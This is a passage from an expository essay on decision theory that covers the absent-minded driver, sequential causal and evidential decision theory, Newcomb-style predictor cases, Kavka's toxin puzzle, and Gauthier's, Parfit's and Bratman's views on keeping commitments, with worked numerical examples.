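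The separation proof assumed that the agent acts only once on any given observation. The driver may act twice on the same one, and his first act determines whether there is a second. His predicament looks different if he can randomise. Suppose he continues with probability p at every exit. His plan is then worth

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

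When he reaches an exit, he has no reason to abandon this plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he should assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he is at the first exit and continues, following the plan at the second will get him 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 on average. If he is already at the second, continuing gets him 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. If he instead thought he was equally likely to be at either exit, leaving would be worth 2 and continuing only 1.5, so he would leave.

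Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations differ at the planning and action stages but deny that this is inconsistent. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the way Piccione and Rubinstein set up the problem. He argues that we can and should describe decisions so that an agent never faces two indistinguishable choices in one history, which removes the paradox. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein explain that they were criticizing the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. The calculation above supports Aumann, Hart and Perry, but only if the driver's beliefs about his location take account of his own policy.

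### Sequences of acts in CDT and EDT

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives a general model of an agent that acts, observes something, and acts again. The world has a hidden state, such as the contents of a box, which can be correlated with what the agent does. The agent could evaluate its next act alone or the whole policy it will follow from now on.

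For CDT this makes no difference. CDT treats an act as an intervention, which means setting the act from outside and ignoring whatever would normally have produced it. The act is then no evidence about the hidden state. If h is the history so far and a is the next act, the probability of the next observation e is

Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

whether the agent intervenes on a alone or on its entire policy. Later acts affect only later observations, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever those acts are, so they drop out of the calculation.

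This is compatible with Soares and Fallenstein's expectation that a causal agent will behave differently once it selects policies. They imagine the agent's policy as settled before the blackmailer makes his prediction, so the policy can influence the prediction. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the hidden state is already in place when the agent first acts.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) splits into two theories because an evidential agent treats its own acts as evidence. In one, the agent updates only on its next act, and in the other, on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues describe the first agent as attending to "what I do next" and the second as attending to "the kind of agent I am".

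A variant of the smoking lesion separates the act-based and policy-based versions of evidential decision theory. An agent has an even chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and later makes them ill. Illness has a utility of −10, and seeing a doctor, who can remove the parasite, has a utility of −4. An agent who doesn't see the doctor may meet a kitten, which healthy agents always do and infected agents do one time in five. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but infected agents are much more likely to pet it, so both versions recommend against it. The act-based version puts the chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten at 0.40. This gives skipping the doctor a value of about −4.3, which is worse than −4, so the agent goes. The policy-based version also updates, at the start, on the fact that the agent would leave a kitten alone. This lowers the chance to 0.32 and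 raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

That last result depends on the model giving the agent a second, meaningless choice, with both options equally likely, even when no kitten appears. Without that choice, the 0.32 becomes 0.49 and the policy-based version recommends the doctor too, because a history with no kitten fits the policy of leaving kittens alone, however ill the agent is. To get the intended result reliably, one would have to update on the agent's disposition, not just on the acts it performs.

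### A contract to take one box

Everitt and colleagues also add a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign an agreement under which it owes a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, taking both boxes would gain it $1,000 and cost it $2,000, so it will take one. The predictor sees this and fills the opaque box. With a predictor who is wrong one time in a hundred about agents who don't sign, the four policies have these values:

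| Policy | Value in both versions of EDT | Value in CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse the contract because they will take one box without it. The causal agent pays $300,000 to sign the contract and then takes one box.

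The causal figures assume that an agent who hasn't signed thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. Under CDT, the agent should sign at this price as long as it puts the probability of a full box below 0.699. A causal agent who knows that it will take both boxes should put that probability close to 0.01, and would then pay far more than $300,000 to sign, as in the earlier calculation of what binding is worth.

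EDT runs into trouble if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes whatever it sees. An evidential agent therefore avoids looking. The policy-based version of EDT initially assigns $990,000 to the policy of looking and then taking one box, the same as it assigns to not looking. But Everitt and colleagues require a policy to remain best at every later point, and this one doesn't. An agent can therefore update on its whole policy without sticking to it.

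They judge the theories by who ends up with the most utility, and conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, objects to this kind of test. He argues that for almost any two theories, each does better on average in some cases, and he gives a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

### Plans that a causal agent can't carry out

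Even a causal agent who plans ahead may find that the best plan differs from the best acts. Arif Ahmed used a case called Newcomb Insurance against CDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and Schwarz examines it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After the agent chooses, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she has to bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that he was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

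Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor infallibly foresees what she chooses, but not how the coin will land. The payoffs are as follows, with averages for the coin:

| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
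| Both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

Suppose first that she can choose a whole plan at once. Schwarz holds that a causal agent may choose an option only if it still has the highest causal expected utility once she expects to choose it. If she expects to take one box, she should think that the predictor foresaw this, so taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong looks better. If she expects to take both, taking one and betting that he was wrong looks better. The only plan that meets this condition is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, which is worth $75 on average.

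Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. However many boxes she takes, she should afterwards bet that the predictor was right. Knowing this, she can decide to take one box and expect $125, because taking both would get her only $25. Schwarz thinks she should take one box. In the first stage, she could also decide to take both boxes, or to toss the coin, and then have no reason to change her mind, but he favours a form of CDT that picks the best of the options that meet this condition.

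She therefore does better by choosing one act at a time, which is a problem for the claim that policy selection never does worse than updating. The $125 plan is available to an agent who selects policies causally, but she can't settle on it, because another plan looks better as soon as she expects to follow it. An evidential agent could settle on it.

Ahmed objects that, whatever the prediction, an agent who takes one box and bets that the predictor was right ends up $50 worse off than if she had taken both and bet that he was wrong. He thinks that if this is a good reason to reject one-boxing, as causal theorists hold, it is also a good reason to reject a sequence of choices. Schwarz replies that the agent controls only one choice at a time and should treat her later choice like somebody else's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by betraying the other. Both would be better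 off if neither did, but this doesn't show that either has chosen badly.

### Versions of dynamic consistency

Principles of dynamic consistency require plans and acts to fit together. One of them is that if a plan would be a rational choice for an agent choosing among plans, she could rationally carry out each of its acts. The coin case is a counterexample to this principle, at least for the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers. Schwarz assumes throughout that the agent's basic desires are stable and that she learns nothing relevant between her choices.

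One of several alternatives he considers is that if a plan maximises expected utility, each act in it will too, once she has performed the earlier ones. He finds this highly implausible for CDT, because a plan may maximise expected utility only while she believes she won't follow it. For example, while she expects to take one box, the plan that looks best is to take both and bet that the predictor was wrong. But once she has taken both, she expects to lose the bet.

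The version he finds most often in the literature says that if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it will be choosable at any later point after she has carried out the earlier parts. To test it, he proves a lemma about plans and their continuations. Let P be the plan A₁ … Aₙ, and let EU_P be causal expected utility as calculated by someone who is sure that she will follow P. If P is at least as good as every other plan by this measure, then

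EU_P(Aᵢ … Aₙ) ≥ EU_P(Bᵢ … Bₙ)

for every alternative way Bᵢ … Bₙ of continuing from stage i. The proof relies on the assumption that supposing a different later act doesn't change the past. Since she is sure that her earlier acts were the ones in P, comparing continuations amounts to comparing P with other plans that begin in the same way, and P is at least as good as all of them.

This version therefore holds in permissive CDT, which allows any option that survives its own adoption. It fails if the agent must pick the best surviving option, as Schwarz shows with a case about two buttons. If a predictor expected her to press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If he expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only plan that survives is to press both, for $10. But once she has pressed the first button, stopping there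 also survives and is worth $12, so she should drop the plan.

Permissive CDT also avoids the problem in the coin case, because it allows her to toss the coin and then bet that the predictor was wrong. Schwarz shows that the theory lets her carry out any choosable plan in a wide class of cases, including those in which she always knows what she would do later if she acted differently now. His proof also assumes that if she is sure what she will do now and what she will do later, she is sure that if she did the first, she would do the second.

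In the comments on the post, Dmitri Gallow offered a harder case. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expected her to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Whatever she believes about the prediction, exchanging looks $40 better than keeping the box she has. But any plan to exchange is worse than picking the box she would exchange for at the start and keeping it. So if any plan is permissible at the start, she can't rationally carry it out. Schwarz answered that she should remain undecided at the start, and that a predictor who can foresee how her indecision ends may be supplying new information, which Schwarz's principles exclude. He admitted that the case still worried him.

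Conflicts like this can cost money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a series of choices in which CDT leads to a certain loss. Schwarz describes a version of it in *More troublesome sequential choices*. A predictor offers a CDT agent two boxes at $1 each and lets her buy at most one. He has put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy. He can't have expected her to buy both, so she must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. She therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box. But he has probably left the box she buys empty. If she foresees this before he makes the offer, she will pay 20 cents to avoid it, although a policy of buying neither box would have cost her nothing.

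### Treating the predictor as a copy of the agent

CDT might reach the best policy if the agent changed her beliefs about where she is. Neal and others suggested that someone facing Newcomb's problem might be a simulation that the predictor is running. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea can go.

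If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. With an even chance of each, CDT favours one-boxing by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and it would still favour one-boxing if the chance of being the simulation were slightly more than one in a thousand.

If the predictor is less accurate, there is more than one way to assign these probabilities. Suppose he is right 75 per cent of the time because he tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. An agent who thinks that finding herself in the problem tells her nothing about the coin will put her chance of being the simulation at 1/4. If she instead counts the expected number of copies in each situation, she will put it at 1/3. The absent-minded driver used the second method when he gave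 the first exit a probability of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that with beliefs formed by the second method, CDT always permits the policy that is best ex ante, provided everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her.

The same approach works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent seeing tails. An agent who sees tails is then equally likely to be real, in which case paying loses her $100, or simulated, in which case paying secures $10,000. By ordinary causal reasoning, paying is worth $4,950 to her, as it was before the toss. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein say their blackmailed agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

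Many things that depend on an agent's policy aren't copies of her, though. Cooper and colleagues imagine Dorothea, who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

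F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated copies of her and one real one, and assign a probability of 1/7 to being the real one. CDT then permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy ex ante.

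Cooper and colleagues extend the method to cases that no set of simulations could reproduce exactly. In these cases, Dorothea weights each thing that depends on her by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that with these weights CDT permits the best policy whenever the dependence is differentiable, which means roughly that it changes smoothly with her policy.

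The method can fail if the dependence is discontinuous, so that a tiny change in her policy could abruptly change what somebody else does. In some problems of this kind, CDT doesn't permit the best policy, whatever reasonable beliefs she has about where she is. Cooper and colleagues count her beliefs as reasonable if she gives some probability to being each exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that her policy rules out. The method can also fail when the things that depend on her randomise together instead of independently.

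Where it succeeds, it permits the best policy but also permits others. In Dorothea's case, CDT permits always defecting, and it also permits cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the worst policy she could have. Her expected utility is about 2.19 under the best policy, 2.08 if she always defects, and 1.68 under the worst.

The beliefs themselves may also be hard to accept. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, Dorothea could see that she wasn't Theodora, and on the usual rules she would then assign zero probability to being Theodora. Cooper and colleagues point out that this can stop CDT from permitting the best policy, so they allow Dorothea to identify with people who see different things than she does. They suggest that identifying with something might depend only on how it behaves or functions, but a causal theorist who thinks Dorothea knows who she is has no reason to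 agree.

They also calculate ex ante value evidentially, by asking what Dorothea should expect given that she has a certain policy. CDT applied ex ante would still favour two-boxing if Newcomb's predictor relied on something the agent can't influence, such as her genes.

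## Does a reason to commit become a reason to carry out the commitment?

An agent who suspects she is a predictor's simulation can sometimes reach her best policy by ordinary causal reasoning. Most people would give a simpler reason for carrying out a plan, which is that they made it. Everyday plans make it hard to tell whether having planned an act is a reason to do it, because someone who planned a trip to the dentist usually still has other good reasons to go when the day comes. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which the agent's only possible reason to act is her earlier plan.

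### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a billionaire who offers a man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do him no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which the man trusts completely, will check whether he has the intention, and if he does, he will get the money tomorrow morning. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and he may change his mind once it is in his account.

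He would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. He first thinks of intending tonight to drink the toxin and then changing his mind after midnight, but someone who plans to change his mind doesn't intend to drink. He then considers actually drinking it, but he will know by 10 a.m. whether he has the money, and drinking the toxin that afternoon can't change that. Under EDT, he has no more reason to drink than Parfit's hitchhiker had to pay once he was home.

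The man's son, who works for the Pentagon, suggests that he bind himself. He could sign away everything he owns to the political party he likes least if he fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill him in that event. But his daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and ways of forgetting the facts. He can only make up his mind to drink, and this turns out to be very difficult. We can set out the difficulty in steps:

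1. Tomorrow afternoon he will have a strong reason not to drink, and no reason to drink.
2. He is rational, so he won't drink.
3. He knows all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something while being sure that he won't do it.
5. So he can't form the intention tonight.

In Kavka's own explanation, intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, such as its consequences. The million dollars gives the man a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, he would only have to give himself one at midnight. Kavka thinks reasons for action limit what people can intend much as evidence limits what they can believe.

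A reason to commit to an act is usually also a reason to carry it out. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, begins with a popular account of ordinary action, in which people form intentions because they have reasons to do what they intend, and those intentions lead them to do it. In the toxin puzzle, however, the billionaire pays for the intention alone. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just by deciding to drink, but disagree about why. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, discusses one explanation, which is that the prize is only a "state-given" reason, a reason to be in a certain state of mind, and that such reasons aren't real reasons to intend anything.

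The step-by-step argument assumes that deciding to drink would give the man no reason to drink. If it gave him a strong enough reason, he could foresee that he would drink, and could then form the intention.

### Three ways to face a change of mind

A simpler example shows how much depends on this. A woman has to give a lecture tomorrow morning, and friends have invited her to dinner tonight. At noon she decides whether to go. If she goes, she decides at nine o'clock whether to stop after one glass of wine or to keep drinking. She knows that by nine her preferences will have changed. To use invented numbers:

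| Path through the tree | Value to her at noon | Value to her at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | No longer available |
| Go, and stop after one glass | 8 | 4 |
| Go, and keep drinking | 0 | 6 |

If she chooses myopically, she picks the path that looks best at noon without asking whether she will keep to it. She goes to dinner meaning to have one glass, but reconsiders at nine and keeps drinking, an outcome worth 0 by her noon standards.

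A sophisticated chooser works out what she would do at nine. Since she would keep drinking, going to dinner is worth only 0, so she stays at home and gets 5. This is Strotz's consistent planning. If she could order a taxi to take her away at nine, and the fare reduced the value of the evening to 7, she would order it. Binding herself is useful to a sophisticated chooser because she takes her later choices as given when she plans.

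Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser goes to dinner and stops after one glass because that was her plan, so she gets 8 without needing the taxi. Unlike someone who has bound herself, she could have another glass at nine, but she chooses not to. As Meacham pointed out about willpower, an agent who always maximises expected utility at the moment of choice can't do this. McClennen therefore can't just recommend a stronger will. He needs a different view of which act is rational at nine.

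In the toxin puzzle, a sophisticated chooser knows that he won't drink, so he doesn't form the intention to drink and gets no money. A resolute chooser forms the intention and drinks, so he gets the million and is ill for a day. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decision theorist should drink, because a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking.

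The myopic chooser does best. At midnight he sincerely intends to drink the toxin, because taking the money and the illness is the best course he can plan, and he doesn't foresee that he will reconsider. The scanner detects the intention. The next afternoon he pours the toxin away and keeps the million. Kavka's man can't do this only because he foresees that he would change his mind. The same approach would work on a driver in the desert who could detect lies but couldn't predict what an honest man would later do. It works only for someone who fails to predict his own later choice, so it is of little use as advice.

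### Gauthier's argument

David Gauthier argued from the 1970s onwards that a good reason to make a commitment can become a good reason to keep it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever will be best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit her more, provided that she does better this way than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier assumes that people can often, though not always, tell which kind they are dealing with.

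Suppose, with simpler numbers than his, that cheating a cooperator is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual non-cooperation 1, and falling victim to a cheat 0. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, the other cheats her with probability q. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates. The average payoffs are then

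Constrained: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

Straightforward: 1 + 2 × r × q

Constrained maximisers do better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r, where r is their share of the population. This means p has to be more than three times q if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times q if they make up a tenth.

When this condition holds, a self-interested person would do well to be a constrained maximiser. That is a claim about a disposition, and Parfit could agree with it. Gauthier also claims that each of her cooperative acts is rational. We can lay out his argument as four premises:

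1. Rationality depends on how well an agent serves her aim, which Gauthier takes to be that her life go as well as possible.
2. It is therefore rational for her to have whatever disposition to choose serves this aim best.
3. Among people who can often read one another's intentions, that disposition includes keeping a promise that she gained by making, even when breaking it would now pay.
4. If a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational.

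It follows that keeping the costly promise is rational.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a version of this argument that refers to ways of deliberating instead of dispositions. He illustrates it with a story adapted from Hume, in which a farmer's promise has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if she expects help in return, but the farmer doesn't care about her and is about to retire to Florida, where nobody will know what he did. He is a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity.

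If the farmer considers only how his life will go from the moment of choice, he therefore can't sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone. Gauthier rejects the defence that the farmer has still done as well as a rational person could. He argues that rationality doesn't limit what a person can do in the way a lack of talent does. A rational person chooses for good reasons among the things she is able to do, and the farmer is able to help his neighbour.

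Gauthier also considers the suggestion that a promise would give the farmer a reason to help, but a weaker one than his reason to stay at home. The farmer still couldn't promise, because he would know in advance that his reason to stay at home was stronger. He also couldn't promise if his reason to help were strongest when he made the promise and weakest when he had to keep it, because he would foresee that change.

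This shows that the farmer can make the promise only if he believes he will have sufficient reason to help, but that belief could be useful to him and still be false.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit accepts that a rational person may want a disposition to act against her own interests, but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. His clearest example is the householder who took a drug to defeat a robber. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is rational to have, the man was rational even when he begged the robber to go on torturing him. Parfit thinks he obviously wasn't, and calls this a case of rational irrationality.

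Gauthier could point out in reply that the drugged man isn't deliberating, so his behaviour doesn't follow from any way of deliberating. He could also say that the man's ravings serve his aims rather well, since they convince the robber that threats are useless.

Neither reply works against a case that Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts from Parfit. Everyone can see that Tom is disposed to carry out his threats, however much doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that gives him an equally visible disposition to ignore threats, and the next day Tom leaves him alone. Later, a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

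Joe may be thinking clearly when he ignores the threat, but ignoring it serves none of his aims. Chappell concludes that Joe was wise to acquire the disposition and foolish to act on it. One commenter objected that Joe doesn't want to be irrational; he only wants Tom to believe that he will ignore threats. Once Tom believes this, he won't make any, and each man's strategy is then the best reply to the other's. This explains why taking the pill benefits Joe, but it doesn't help him decide what to do if Tom threatens him anyway.

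An objector who Gauthier says might be Parfit thinks the farmer should convince himself that helping his neighbour will be rational, although it won't be. Gauthier traces this view to a mistaken comparison between acts and beliefs. A belief aims at truth, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, so useful ways of thinking can lead to false beliefs. For example, a patient may recover faster if he is sure that he will get well, even if his evidence suggests otherwise. Those who make the comparison assume that acts are also judged by an independent standard, namely whether each makes the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Useful ways of deliberating could then lead to mistaken acts.

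Gauthier denies that acts have any such standard. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, such as sincere promises. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. On this view, the farmer's supposedly false belief is true.

Gauthier admits that his objector's position is consistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, which he thinks we shouldn't accept if we have an alternative. Parfit is willing to accept that people might do better not to believe the true theory of rationality, so this complaint gives him little reason to change his mind. Parfit's strongest evidence is our confidence that Joe shouldn't let himself be blown up, and Gauthier can agree if he gives up the claim that every act expressing a good disposition is rational.

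### Gauthier's restriction

By 1994, Gauthier had limited which commitments he thought an agent should keep. He imagines someone who sincerely promises to meet an acquaintance the next day, come what may, but has forgotten that she needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. Little depends on the meeting, and Gauthier thinks it would plainly be rational for her to break her promise.

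But he doesn't think she may break a promise just because she could have gotten a better deal. Suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If it was worth $100 to her, she should pay what she offered. An owner who knew she felt free to withdraw any offer she later thought too high would be foolish to deal with her.

Gauthier's test compares how well an agent's life will go if she now does the best thing compatible with her commitment to how well it would have gone if she had never made a commitment of that kind. If keeping the commitment leaves her at least as well off, she should keep it. Otherwise, she should ignore it and do whatever will be best from now on.

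The man who drinks the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He should therefore drink it, and since he knows this at midnight, he can form the intention. The hitchhiker should pay the driver, because without his promise he would still be in the desert. He could rationally refuse only if he had promised so much that he would rather have taken his chances in the desert.

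To persuade people who find it mad to drink the toxin, Gauthier imagines that the man could have himself strapped to a couch for the night, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If this satisfied the donor, almost anyone would agree that a million dollars was worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier infers that it must also be rational to decide to drink, which spares the man the night on the couch. An objector can accept that deciding would be an easier way to get the money, if the man could do it, and still hold that drinking would be irrational. On the couch the man never has to choose to drink, so the comparison doesn't show that he would have a reason to drink if he did have to choose.

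Gauthier's test has different results for threats. Two neighbours share a lane to the public road and maintain it together. The one who lives further along proposes to stop helping, because he knows that the other will have to maintain her part anyway. She threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he stops. If he stops and she carries out her threat, she will have no usable lane. If she had never threatened him, she would have maintained it alone, which she prefers. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and since she knows this, she can't sincerely make it.

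A promise of this kind differs from a threat in that it falls due only after it has worked. By the time the farmer has to keep his promise, the neighbour has helped with the harvest and the farmer has got what he wanted. A person has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, and by then has learned that making it was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed beforehand. For this reason, Gauthier here retracts his earlier defence of the rationality of deterrence.

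The same restriction excludes some promises that would benefit both sides. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If she helps him and he helps her in return, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. Promising to help her, and doing so whatever happens, is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, when he would have had 5 if he had made no promise, so he should break it. The only sincere promise he can make is to help if he is lucky. His neighbour would get 10 from an unconditional promise and 9 by not helping him, but she would expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the conditional promise, so she turns him down.

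Gauthier avoids some of these limits by applying his test to policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating against price cuts. The policy deters nine competitors, which is worth 20 each time, but a tenth cuts its prices anyway, and retaliating would cost the firm 50. Considered alone, retaliating isn't worthwhile. But if the firm retaliates, it will still be 9 × 20 − 50 = 130 better off than if it had never had the policy, so under Gauthier's test it should retaliate. It shouldn't if retaliating would cost more than 180.

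He therefore excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No policy could have gained her enough to make up for that. The exclusion also covers Joe, if we suppose that he adopted his policy of ignoring threats by deciding to and not by taking a pill. Ignoring the bomb would harm him more than the policy had ever helped him, so he should shine Tom's shoes. Gauthier's restriction gives a sensible verdict on that last choice, but it takes away the disposition that had protected Joe. If Tom can see that Joe reasons like this, he will also see that a bomb still works, and Joe will be shining shoes every day.

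The move to policies faces a further objection. By the time the tenth competitor cuts its prices, the firm has already gained from deterring the other nine, and it will keep those gains whether or not it retaliates. The toxin drinker likewise has his million by the time he has to drink. Anyone who thinks the drinker has no reason to drink should also think the firm has no reason to retaliate. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who acts on those reasons will do best as judged from every point in time.

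### Bratman on reconsidering an intention

Michael Bratman also thinks that past decisions have some authority over present ones. In his account, people have limited time and attention, and need to coordinate their activities with each other and with their own later activities. They therefore settle on partial plans and fill in the details as they go. This works only if they don't constantly reopen settled questions.

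In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman examines how readily people should reconsider their prior intentions. People often leave an intention alone simply out of habit. Someone who has decided on a route to work, for example, doesn't rethink it at every junction. Bratman judges such habits by their consequences, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it comes from a good habit.

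This resembles Gauthier's link between dispositions and acts, but Bratman applies it only where the agent doesn't deliberate. He wants to avoid a version of what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, keeping to a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. The man with the toxin has been deliberating since midnight about whether to drink it, so a good habit of not reconsidering can't give him a reason to drink.

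In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman discusses people who do reconsider. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects both resolute and sophisticated choice. He thinks resolute choosers can't change course when they have good reason to rank their options differently. But he also thinks people should sometimes keep to a plan they would now rather abandon, and sophisticated choice can't explain why.

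Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers a policy like that of the woman at dinner, who plans to drink only one glass. He questions whether a person's present ranking of her options must always settle what it is rational for her to do, and proposes a no-regret condition. Roughly, it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preferences if, once the plan has run its course, one would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. At nine o'clock the woman would rather keep drinking, but she can foresee that she would regret it tomorrow. She should therefore stop after one glass, as a resolute chooser would.

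The man with the toxin can foresee no such regret. If he pours it away, he will be pleased tomorrow evening that he did, so he should pour it away, and he can't form the intention tonight. The positions compare as follows:

| | Drink the toxin? | Pay the driver? | Carry out a single threat that has failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | No | No | No |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
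| Parfit | No, but he should become someone who would, if he can | No, but he should become someone who would, if he can | No, even if it paid to become someone who would |
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes | No, unless it belongs to a policy that leaves the agent better off |
| Bratman | No | No | No |

In these three cases, Bratman's condition gives the same answers as sophisticated choice, because by the time the agent has to act, she has already received the benefits of the commitment or missed them. In the dinner case, by contrast, the benefit is a clear head tomorrow, which the woman can still secure or lose at nine o'clock. Bratman and Gauthier disagree about whether an agent can have a reason to act that comes entirely from a benefit she has already received.

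Bratman's condition fits most people's judgements about both the wine and toxin cases, but it needs to explain why an agent's opinion tomorrow should outweigh her opinion tonight, since she won't always be wiser tomorrow. One answer is that a planning agent cares about how her present choice will look to her when the plan is complete, but this may not be true of someone who at nine o'clock cares only about the next glass.

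Bratman's condition also has a drawback that Gauthier's theory avoids. A hitchhiker who would be ashamed of cheating his rescuer would regret keeping the money, so he could promise sincerely and be believed. Parfit's hitchhiker cares only about himself and would never regret keeping the money, so under the condition he is still left in the desert.

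## Should an agent honour commitments it never made but would have made?

The hitchhiker could make a promise, and the man with the toxin had until midnight to decide. But someone may first hear about a predictor when she is already standing in front of its boxes, too late to bind herself or form a plan. According to several recent theories, she should still do whatever she would have committed to if she had had the chance.

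### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The usual test for these theories is a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), in which the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

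Suppose she sees the million. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. She should take both under CDT, and also under EDT, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is in the box. The predictor usually foresees this, so agents who follow either theory can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

If she could have bound herself before the prediction, she would have chosen to leave the $1,000 behind if she saw the million and to take it if she didn't. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate what this ideal commitment is worth:

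0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

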